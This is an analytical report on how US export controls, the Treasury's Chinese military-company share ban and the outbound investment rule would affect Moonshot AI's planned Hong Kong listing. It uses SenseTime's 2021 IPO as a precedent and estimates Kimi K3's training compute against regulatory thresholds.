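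BIS did add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 25 November because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names all seven, and Moonshot is not among them. Most of the seven belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based group that provides Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asian data centres. The group's Thai company is on the list, but its listing alone does not connect it with the servers Kratsios described.

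Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Its listing shows that American officials were worried about at least one part of Alibaba's business outside China, but not that Apex was connected to Moonshot's cluster.

Moonshot itself appears to be on no American blacklist as of early December 2026, including the Entity List, the Treasury's list of companies whose shares Americans may not buy, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The government has publicly accused the company and opened an investigation, but no listing has been reported.

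### Whether the shortage is surprising

The Next Web called it odd that a laboratory supposedly short of computing power would run out of it. The explanation may be that a company can have enough chips to train a model but far too few to serve it to everyone who wants it. Training needs a large cluster for a limited time, while serving needs chips for as long as people use the model, and more as customers arrive.

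This seems to have happened to Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot reportedly serves its models on H20s, and it recommends at least 64 of them to run K3. The model's size made the shortage worse because each additional copy takes up many chips.

Moonshot's search for additional chips is better evidence of the effect of export controls. An American laboratory with $3.5 billion in new funding could order Blackwell servers and wait for delivery, but Moonshot could not lawfully buy them. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that Chinese AI chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and on back order for several months.

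Semafor, also citing The Information, reported that Moonshot had combined capacity from several cloud providers for K3 and was looking for more advanced Nvidia chips for its next model. Every AI company wants more chips, so the search is weak evidence that Moonshot's access to them was limited. Joining servers across different data centres is stronger evidence, because connections between buildings are usually slower than connections inside one, and a company that could buy a large cluster would have little reason to take on the extra engineering.

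Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that export controls had limited Chinese labs' computing capacity and that "they talk about it all the time." He thinks this also makes releasing a model's weights more attractive, since other companies can then run the model on their own hardware. He doesn't think the controls fully explain why labs release weights.

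The shortage is therefore more consistent with a real limit on chips than The Next Web suggested. Such a limit would reduce what Moonshot could do with the money from a listing.

### Failure or delay

People who think the controls failed can point to the speed of China's progress. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for another six months. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese laboratories well behind, they were not doing so in July 2026.

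The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia. Meituan, one of Moonshot's investors, announced in June that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued after K3's release that shutting China out pushes it to build its own technology. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that argument, but Meituan's model gives his argument some support.

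The case that the controls slowed Moonshot starts with its scattered chips, its waiting list for customers and its search for hardware that it could not openly buy. CSIS, writing about DeepSeek in 2025, added that chips keep working for years, so a laboratory can benefit from a loophole long after the government closes it. The think tank attributed DeepSeek's success largely to the legal sales of A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, and expected later controls to take time to have their full effect.

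One could use this argument to explain away almost any strong Chinese model, including Moonshot's, as the result of an earlier mistake, but by July 2026 the October 2023 rules were nearly three years old. It also depends on controls getting tighter, and Washington loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026. CSIS itself wrote that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them."

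K3's test scores cannot settle the matter. Moonshot claimed at launch that K3 substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Gordon, but Scientific American found that K3 trailed Sol on some of the tests Moonshot had published. Both accounts place K3 among the leading models, so the controls did not prevent a Chinese company from building an excellent model.

The scores don't account for any experiments that Moonshot gave up for lack of chips, or for how many customers it can serve. A laboratory that runs fewer experiments will probably produce fewer good models over time, even if one of them matches Fable 5 on every test. The evidence on chips suggests that the controls made Moonshot's work harder and more expensive but didn't keep it far from the frontier. How long they delayed Moonshot is unknown, and estimating this would require the company's own records of what it tried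 to buy and when it got it.

### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The rules on renting chips changed on 19 November 2026, more than two months after The Next Web's article. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre to have a licence if they know that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also applies if the data centre already has the chips when it starts serving such a company. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

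The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP. About 570 chips at the ceiling of the January H200 policy would reach it, as would 20,000 chips rated at 600 each. The limit counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one large service across connected sites, which makes it relevant to the method Moonshot reportedly used for K3.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Moonshot reportedly hopes to list in the same quarter as the deadline, so its prospectus may have to warn investors that it could lose some of its rented chips. The threat of restrictions should worry a Thai or Malaysian operator that expects to buy more Nvidia hardware, but it is weaker against a Chinese operator that already can't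 buy Blackwells lawfully.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with American parents. Together, the two requirements largely close the route that allowed a Chinese laboratory to rent chips in Southeast Asia. Their effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether it can find out who is using the chips. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

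The Treasury and the National Security Council directed work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The rule came during a public dispute over Megaspeed, in which Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

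Congress has been considering a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS directly regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule is less direct because it requires licences for the chips in a data centre. It does not entirely overturn BIS's old position that cloud computing is not an export, according to Wiley's alert. The bill would therefore still matter, especially if a cloud company challenged the rule in court.

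The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) identifies the Senate version as S. 3519 and expects cloud companies will have to check foreign customers more closely if the bill becomes law.

Other proposals were before the Senate in mid-November. One would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China, and another would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. A third would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips so it could detect when they reached unauthorised places. Tracking would be directly relevant to the Alibaba cluster, because whether the supply was legal depends partly on where the cluster is.

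## SenseTime's 2021 listing and the US ban on buying its shares

The US government has disrupted a Chinese AI company's Hong Kong IPO before. In December 2021, the US Treasury put a SenseTime company on an investment blacklist on the day SenseTime was due to price its shares, so The Next Web's remark that the money "was left alone" is too broad. SenseTime still listed, 13 days later than planned, and raised nearly as much as it had hoped.

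SenseTime was founded in 2014 and mainly sells facial recognition software. It had raised $5.2 billion in 12 private rounds, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors* (2021). The South China Morning Post (2021) noted that the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019, along with more than 20 other Chinese firms, over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Biometric Update reported that the designation had discouraged Western banks from working on the IPO, although it did not bar them. HSBC was the only Western bank that worked on it.

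### How the ban works

President Donald Trump created the ban in November 2020 with Executive Order 13959, which covered what the government called Communist Chinese military companies. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14032* (2021) replaced the earlier order's main provisions and added surveillance technology as a ground for listing a company. It initially named 59 companies, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2021).

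The Treasury keeps the resulting list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List). SDNs are the people and firms on the Treasury's main sanctions list. Americans must freeze any SDN property they hold and generally may not deal with SDNs. The NS-CMIC List restricts only trading in securities.

The order binds American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. They may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of a company listed under the order, or any traded securities derived from them or designed to give exposure to them. The ban applies on any exchange and in any currency, so it covers Hong Kong shares, but it does not cover shares in a private company.

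The Treasury Secretary can add a company to the list after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of State, that it operates or has operated in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. The Treasury Secretary can also add a company that owns or controls such a business, or that is owned or controlled by such a business or by one already on the list. Neither building a powerful AI model nor acquiring restricted chips is a ground for adding a company.

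The ban takes effect 60 days after the determination, and Americans have 365 days from the determination to sell any shares they hold. They can keep the shares, but the order also prohibits sales, so after the deadline they need the Treasury's permission to sell.

The ban rests on a national emergency that the president must renew every year. Trump renewed it in November 2025 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2025), and the next renewal was due in November 2026.

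### Blacklisted on pricing day

SenseTime published its prospectus on 7 December 2021, offering 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each to raise up to $767 million. The company had cut its target from $2 billion earlier that year, according to the Reuters account in The Financial Express, so the blacklisting does not explain the reduction.

Nine cornerstone investors had promised to buy $450 million of the shares, according to The Standard's *SenseTime sale on hold amid US ban*. These investors commit to a fixed sum before an offering opens and agree not to sell for some months, which reassures other buyers. Large American institutions could also take part.

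SenseTime was due to price its IPO on Friday, 10 December, according to IFR's *SenseTime is blacklisted on the day its IPO was due to price*. The US Treasury announced sanctions against people and organisations in several countries that same day, which was International Human Rights Day. It added SenseTime Group Limited to the NS-CMIC List because SenseTime owned a Shenzhen company that had developed software to determine people's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, according to *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*. The Shenzhen company had highlighted its ability to recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks in its patent applications.

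The announcement did not mention the IPO, so the Treasury may have chosen the date to mark the occasion rather than to disrupt the sale. In its *Company Statement*, SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension."

On 13 December, SenseTime postponed the listing and promised to refund everyone who had applied for shares. It would have to file again if it did not complete the sale by 9 January.

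### Which SenseTime the Treasury named

SenseTime Group Limited was a Hong Kong subsidiary of SenseTime Group Inc., the Cayman Islands company that was selling shares. The subsidiary had no publicly traded securities and did not plan to issue any, so the ban had nothing to apply to.

SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus*, published on 20 December, set out this argument on the advice of the American law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. The lawyers relied on published Treasury guidance that the ban on a company covers its subsidiaries only if the Treasury lists them too. By contrast, sanctions under the main list automatically extend to any company in which people or firms on that list own at least half. The guidance refers to subsidiaries, but the lawyers applied the same principle to a parent company. They concluded that Americans could lawfully buy SenseTime's shares in the offering and trade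 them afterwards.

SenseTime had made a similar argument about the Entity List. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported in September that the same law firm had concluded that only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, was subject to the list's restrictions. IPVM (2023), a publication that covers the surveillance industry, calls both arguments loopholes. The Treasury could have closed the loophole in its own list by naming the parent company, since the order allows it to list any company that owns a surveillance business.

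SenseTime excluded American investors anyway because it was worried about what Washington might do next, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of the American rules. This was more cautious than the law required. Even if the Treasury had named the parent, the ban would not have taken effect until 8 February 2022, almost six weeks after the shares began trading. The exclusion was therefore SenseTime's own decision, although news reports generally attributed it to the ban.

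### Who bought the shares instead

The relaunched offering had the same number of shares and the same price range as the first.

| | First attempt | Relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Shares offered | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Price | HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 (range) | HK$3.85 (final) |
| Cornerstone commitments | $450 million | $512 million |
| American investors | large institutions allowed | excluded |
| First day of trading | 17 December (planned) | 30 December |

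The overseas cornerstone investors dropped out, Yicai Global reported, and Chinese investors committed more than enough to replace them. Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*, identified two of the buyers as state-backed. According to the company's filings, the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, a national fund whose largest shareholder belongs to the central government, took 27% of the shares on offer. Xuhui Capital, funded by a Shanghai district government, took 20%, and an investment company owned by the city of Shanghai took almost 10%.

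These three bought about 57% of the offering, and all nine cornerstone investors bought 69%, according to SenseTime's *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results* (2021). Three other buyers linked to Shanghai's state-owned asset manager bought a further 16%.

SenseTime raised $740 million, only $27 million less than the most it could have raised in its first attempt. The banks also sold 225 million extra shares under an over-allotment option, bringing the total to $851 million, according to the South China Morning Post. The blacklisting therefore changed who bought the shares much more than how much SenseTime raised.

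SenseTime might have raised less without the state's help. Institutions ordered only 1.5 times the shares set aside for them. Analysts told Reuters that this was among the poorest results for a major Hong Kong deal that year (Murdoch and Wu, 2021). Shifara Samsudeen of LightStream Research blamed the exclusion of American investors. That is plausible, although a Chinese crackdown on technology companies had also hurt demand for Hong Kong listings throughout 2021.

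Small investors in Hong Kong seem to have been less worried. They applied for about HK$3.1 billion of shares in the relaunch. According to The Standard, they had borrowed roughly the same amount to apply for the first offering.

On the first day of trading, the shares rose by as much as 23% and closed 7.3% above the offer price. On 4 January they reached HK$9.70, 152% above the offer price, according to Metro US's *SenseTime shares up 150% since late December IPO*. The offering was only about 4.5% of the company, and investors holding 98.6% of all its shares had agreed not to sell for at least six months. With so few shares available to trade, modest buying could move the price a lot, so the rise does not show that the blacklisting was harmless.

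### SenseTime's funding since 2021

The NS-CMIC List can affect non-American investors. In July 2021, FTSE Russell's *Executive Order 13959* (2021) announced that the index provider would remove companies on the list even from indexes where the Treasury's guidance allowed them to stay. Many funds track an index, so a fund in London or Tokyo may have to sell a removed company's shares because of a US order that does not apply to the fund.

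The choice of subsidiary eventually undid much of this effect for SenseTime. In January 2023, FTSE Russell said that, according to a Treasury letter, American sanctions did not currently prohibit American investors from holding SenseTime's shares. The stock rose by as much as 21% in a day, IPVM reported. If the letter caused the jump, uncertainty about the ban had been holding down the share price for a year, even though the ban did not apply to those shares. SenseTime (2026) reports that MSCI, another index provider, added the company to its China index in February 2026, which gives funds that follow the index a reason to buy the shares.

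SenseTime has also raised money on the exchange since its IPO, including through a sale of new shares that was expected to bring in about HK$2.8 billion (around $360 million) at a net price of roughly HK$1.49 a share. That is about 61% below the IPO price, so the company had to issue far more shares to raise a given amount. The blacklisting may have contributed to the lower price, but SenseTime was already losing money when it listed, and the two effects can't be separated using the price alone.

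Campaigners thought the Treasury should go further. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *CPA Welcomes Biden Administration Action to Impose Capital Markets Sanctions* called for similar bans across the board on Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. In The Guardian's *US sanctioned China’s top facial recognition firm over Uyghur concerns* (2022), Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project called the investment ban "a huge leap in leverage" but wanted more done to keep individuals from funding abuses. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) reported that, within a week of naming SenseTime, the department listed eight more Chinese technology firms, including CloudWalk, another facial recognition company.

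### What a similar listing would do to Moonshot

Moonshot is not on the NS-CMIC List, and the White House's accusations of distillation and export violations would not be enough to put it there. The Treasury would need to find that Moonshot had operated in China's defence or surveillance technology sector. Moonshot, a chatbot company, is a less obvious candidate than SenseTime, whose subsidiary wrote software to identify Uyghurs, but evidence that Moonshot had worked for the Chinese military could be enough.

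The Treasury may also add a company to its list if a listed company owns or controls it, but it would be hard to argue that China Mobile owns or controls Moonshot. China Mobile, one of the 59 companies named in Biden's order, invested in Moonshot in May 2026. It was one of several investors in that round, who together bought no more than about a tenth of Moonshot.

The president could instead issue a new order that makes advanced AI grounds for a share-buying ban, much as Biden added surveillance technology to an order about military companies in 2021. The government would then not have to connect Moonshot with China's military.

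If Moonshot lists at the end of March 2027, the Treasury would have to name it by about the end of January for the ban to be in force on the first day of trading. The Treasury would also have to name the company whose shares will trade. SenseTime's example suggests that the ban might have much of its effect sooner, since Moonshot and its banks might exclude Americans as soon as the Treasury looked likely to name Moonshot.

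A ban that named the right company would keep American funds from buying shares in the IPO or on the exchange afterwards, whether Moonshot listed in Hong Kong or Shanghai. It would probably also keep the shares out of some international indexes. The separate question of whether it would stop American banks from underwriting the offering came up again when the battery maker CATL listed in 2025.

Investors from other countries could still buy shares, and so could the Chinese state. Replacing American buyers would be harder for Moonshot than for SenseTime because a $5 billion offering is almost seven times as large as SenseTime's $740 million. But the Chinese state has plenty of money for this, since the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund alone started with registered capital of 70.7 billion yuan, about $11 billion at the time. If state funds bought shares again, Moonshot would still raise much of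 the same money despite the American ban, and the Chinese government would own more of the company.

The ban would not apply to private funding rounds, which have already brought Moonshot more than it hopes to raise in Hong Kong. The Treasury's guidance also allows Americans to buy goods and services from companies under the ban and sell to them, so Moonshot's possible revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies could go ahead.

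## The US outbound investment rule and how it treats listings

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which The Next Web's article does not mention, restricts American investment in private Chinese AI companies but exempts most purchases of listed shares. It took effect on 2 January 2025, before any of Moonshot's funding rounds in 2026. By contrast, the Treasury ban that SenseTime faced covers listed shares but not private funding.

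### The worry about American investors

Members of Congress have tried to restrict some American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. President Biden acted before Congress did, issuing Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury issued the final regulations in October 2024.

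The order, as recounted in the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), describes a threat from countries that exploit the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. McDermott's *Lessons from the US Treasury's OISP*, a law firm's guide to the programme, lists such benefits, including prestige, help with management, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier financing later on.

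A Silicon Valley venture firm that invests in a young company may also put a partner on the company's board, introduce it to engineers and customers, and persuade other funds to invest. A pension fund that owns a thousandth of a listed company does almost none of this, which is the main reason for treating the two investors differently.

### Banned deals and notifiable deals

The rule applies to US persons and the foreign companies they control. It restricts deals such as buying shares, buying debt that can turn into shares, and setting up joint ventures, but only if the Chinese company works on one of the specified technologies. Investors have to make reasonable inquiries about what the company does, so they can't escape the rule by not asking.

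The rule bans some deals and makes others notifiable, which means the investor may go ahead but must report the deal to the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. Investors must work out which category a deal belongs to and risk a penalty for getting it wrong. Unlike BIS, which issues licences for chips case by case, the Treasury does not license individual deals.

For AI, the category depends on a model's purpose and on how much computation its developer used to train it. Under the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the current regulations, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops any of the following:

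- a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion individual calculations)
- a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA
- a system of any size that is intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance

A deal is notifiable if the company's largest model took more than 10²³ operations to train but fewer than the number that triggers a ban. A deal is also notifiable if the company's AI is meant for certain other uses, including cybersecurity and controlling robots, however many operations its models took.

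American money can also reach a Chinese laboratory through a foreign venture fund. The rule applies when an American institution joins such a fund knowing that it will probably invest in Chinese AI, and the fund then does so. The institution is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million or if the fund promises by contract not to use the institution's money for restricted deals. The rule generally does not cover an endowment that joined a fund before 2025, so some American money could still have reached Moonshot lawfully through its early backers' dollar funds after the rule took effect.

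The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. This count doesn't measure how many investors gave up on a deal because of the rule, which is the effect that matters most.

Penalties can be large compared with the investment. In July 2026, the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press, 2026). But the programme is small. Congress authorised up to $150 million for it, while the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff (the law firm Skadden, *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

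### Whether Kimi K3 crosses the threshold

A standard estimate of the computation used to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. In many large models they are a small part of the total, because the model sends each token through only a few of its components.

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30 times the threshold for notification and a little under a third of the threshold for a ban. An American fund that bought Moonshot shares after K2's release therefore had to at least report the purchase.

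K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the active share is the same as K2's, about 90 billion of them are active. The result then depends on the number of training tokens:

| Training tokens | Estimated operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (same as K2) | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | notifiable |
| 18.6 trillion | 10²⁵ | at the threshold |
| 30 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | banned |

On these assumptions, K3 exceeds the threshold if Moonshot trained it on about a fifth more text than K2. Developers have tended to use more data for each new generation, so K3 probably does exceed it. A smaller share of active parameters would lower the estimate, while reinforcement learning and other training after the main run would raise it.

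The reported Alibaba cluster supports the same conclusion. An H200 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 20,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. Alibaba denies that the chips were H200s, but a cluster a quarter as fast would need only about two months.

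The rule would probably have barred an American fund from investing in Moonshot's private round in the summer of 2026, though an outsider would have had trouble proving that the ban applied. The rule's computation threshold is also a poor measure of a model's quality, particularly if Moonshot saved computation by distilling Claude.

### The exception for listed shares

None of this applies to most purchases of listed shares. Under the publicly traded securities exception, Americans may buy shares that trade on any exchange in the world, or over the counter, even if the company has trained a model far above the threshold. They may not acquire the right to appoint a director, or any other right beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

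It was less clear how the exception applied to an IPO, because investors agree to buy the shares before they are publicly traded. The Treasury addressed this in answers to frequently asked questions on 23 December 2025. The exception applies if the shares are publicly traded when the investor acquires them, even if they were not when the investor signed the agreement. Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026), an update from an American law firm, explains that the relevant moment is settlement, when the shares change hands. If settlement happens after the listing, the purchase is exempt.

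McDermott's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* infers that Americans may even be cornerstone investors, although the Treasury did not say so explicitly. Timing may still matter in Hong Kong, where prospectuses usually provide that share certificates become valid at 8 a.m. on the listing day, shortly before trading opens. A cautious American fund would have its lawyers confirm that it acquires the shares after the listing takes effect.

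The Treasury also exempted follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells additional shares, as long as the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading. Moonshot could therefore list with a small offering and later raise billions of dollars from Americans by selling new shares. It could also sell them bonds that convert only into its listed shares, though the conversion would need its own legal analysis.

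Another change removed a limit on large stakes. Chinese law lets a shareholder with at least 1% of a company propose board candidates. The Treasury used to consider this more than a standard minority right, so an American who reached 1% of a Chinese company could lose the exemption. If Moonshot were worth $55 billion after its IPO, the limit would have been about $550 million per investor. The Treasury now accepts the right to nominate directors if similar shareholders generally have it too.

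The law firm Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes the guidance as broadening the exception. This matters to The Next Web's argument because it means the government considered, less than nine months before Moonshot filed, how its investment rule should apply to listings, and chose to make American participation easier.

### When a bank acquires shares

The December guidance also confirmed that underwriting an IPO is not a covered transaction if the bank acquires no shares, as the Treasury had said when it issued the regulations. A bank that only finds buyers for Moonshot's shares is therefore providing a service that the rule does not cover.

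If the bank does acquire shares, the rule applies to it as to any other buyer, according to *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* (2026) by the international law firm Freshfields. This could happen if an offering sells poorly and the bank has promised to buy the unsold shares.

But the bank may then be able to use the exception for listed shares. Sidley notes that shares a bank acquires under such a promise, called a standby agreement, are exempt if they settle after the listing. Based on both firms' accounts, an American bank has a problem mainly if it acquires Moonshot's shares before they are listed. The banks and the company can largely avoid this by scheduling settlement for after the listing.

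### What Congress changed

Until December 2025, the programme was based on an executive order that any president could revoke. Congress gave it a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December as part of the annual defence bill. The law added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It requires Americans to report certain investments and allows, but does not require, the Treasury to ban others.

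The COINS Act is more lenient toward banks than the current regulations are. It exempts services ancillary to an investment, which Freshfields notes now include an underwriter's temporary ownership of shares. An American bank that took up unsold Moonshot shares and sold them over the following weeks would therefore be exempt even if it had acquired them before the listing. This exemption will take effect only with the new regulations, and until then banks must rely on the December guidance.

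Freshfields also points to a separate power in the act that could affect banks. The president may impose sanctions on particular Chinese companies in the defence or surveillance technology sectors, barring Americans from dealing in their shares and debt. Such sanctions could extend to people who facilitate those deals. Moonshot is a poor fit for this power, for much the same reason as for the NS-CMIC List.

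### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the COINS Act. They would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, however little computation the system used. The proposal calls AI systems "super intelligence" systems, the Trump administration's preferred term. It would also add a broad ban on investment in biotechnology, a field Congress had not named.

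Law firms disagree about how much the proposal would change. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls it "significantly more restrictive" on AI than the current rule. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) describes "modest changes" to the range of technologies and countries, within the same general framework. The change for Moonshot is smaller than WilmerHale's description suggests, because the current rule probably already bars US investors from its private rounds on account of K3. The proposal would matter more for a start-up that builds software on someone else's model and trains no large model of its own.

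Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, explains in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for any single figure to separate advanced models from ordinary ones. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

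The proposal would also use the Pentagon's Section 1260H List of Chinese military companies, which mainly restricts military procurement, to restrict investment. A deal that would otherwise only require notice would be illegal if the Chinese company or one of its affiliates were on the list. Being on BIS's Entity List, which does not itself restrict investment, would have the same effect. This would change little for a company like Moonshot, because the flat ban on AI would already cover its private funding rounds. It would matter more for makers of less advanced chips, which Americans could otherwise invest in if they gave notice.

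Some of the proposed changes concern companies that move abroad. The rule would cover a company that Chinese people or organisations can direct, by contract or otherwise, and would take account of where it does most of its business as well as where it has its headquarters. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus, whose move to Singapore made it hard for American officials to justify reviewing an investment by Benchmark Capital, a Californian venture firm. Moonshot has been moving its parent company in the opposite direction, so it would be covered in any case.

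Wiseman and Tang report that the proposed rule would exclude stock purchases and many other financial investments, and would apply only to investments above $50,000. This fits the COINS Act, which Skadden says largely keeps the existing exceptions. The Treasury also carried over definitions and concepts from the current regulations where they were consistent with the act.

The treatment of IPOs is less certain than that of ordinary trading. The December 2025 guidance interprets the current regulations, so an investor who commits to buy before a listing will need to know whether the Treasury interprets the new regulations the same way. The exemption for banks is more secure because it is in the act itself, but a bank that can't sell its shares without a large loss could need to know how long it can own them before its ownership is no longer "temporary".

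Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. The final regulations will set their own effective date, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), and the new rule would not apply to earlier deals. If Moonshot lists in the first quarter of 2027 as planned, Americans will probably buy its shares under the current rule. A delay of a few months could bring the offering under the new one.

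Early reactions dealt mostly with compliance costs and what comes next. Jason Chipman, a WilmerHale partner, told the Associated Press that companies would need more substantial compliance programmes. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expects a long process that ends in stronger enforcement. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because European companies could otherwise make investments that American ones can't.

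### Five transactions

Suppose that Moonshot is worth $50 billion, that K3 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and that the company sells $5 billion of new shares in Hong Kong. The table compares five transactions that would involve Americans, none of which gives the buyer special rights.

| Transaction | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A US fund buys shares in a private round before the IPO | banned | banned above $50,000, whatever the computation |
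| A US fund buys shares in the IPO | exempt if it acquires them after the listing | probably exempt, if the Treasury keeps its current reading |
| A US bank sells shares for a fee | not covered | not covered, because the COINS Act exempts underwriting services |
| A US bank takes up unsold shares | exempt if it acquires them after the listing, banned if before | exempt while its ownership is temporary |
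| A US investor buys on the exchange afterwards | exempt | exempt |

An American fund that buys $100 million of new shares from Moonshot in a private round breaks the law. If K3 had stayed below the threshold, the fund could have made the same purchase legally but would have had to report it. A later listing does not make the purchase legal, because the exception covers only shares that were already publicly traded when the fund bought them.

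If the fund waits for the IPO, it can lawfully buy $100 million of new shares. Moonshot again receives the money, less fees, and can spend it on the same researchers and computers, though the fund may have less influence than a private investor would.

Suppose an American bank is responsible for selling $1 billion of the shares. It finds buyers for $900 million and earns a fee, which the rule does not restrict. If the bank has to buy the remaining $100 million itself, it becomes an investor, and that money goes to Moonshot. Under the current rule, the purchase is legal if the bank receives the shares after the listing but illegal if it receives them the day before. Under the COINS Act, the purchase would be legal in either case, provided the bank soon sold the shares. A bank that kept them for years would presumably have to rely on the exception for listed shares instead.

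An American who buys $100 million of Moonshot shares on the exchange a month after the IPO pays the previous holder, not Moonshot. The company may still benefit, because steady demand supports the share price, which lets it raise more per share in a later offering.

The exemptions in the table apply only to the outbound investment rule and would not override a ban under the NS-CMIC List.

### Whether listed shares should be exempt

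The best argument for the exemption rests on the intangible benefits of investment that the order cites. Someone who buys a small stake through a broker does not recruit engineers for Moonshot or advise it on strategy. If Washington's goal is to withhold American expertise and contacts, it makes sense to aim the rule at venture firms.

Another, practical argument is that an index fund may hold thousands of companies and trade every day, so its managers can't investigate how much computation each Chinese company has used. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents American fund managers, asked the Treasury for a rule its members could follow. ICI (2023) called for "careful calibration" and defended the country's long commitment to open investment. The industry had an obvious financial interest, but the difficulty is real. A published list of banned companies is much easier for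 such funds to follow, and Washington already has one, the NS-CMIC List.

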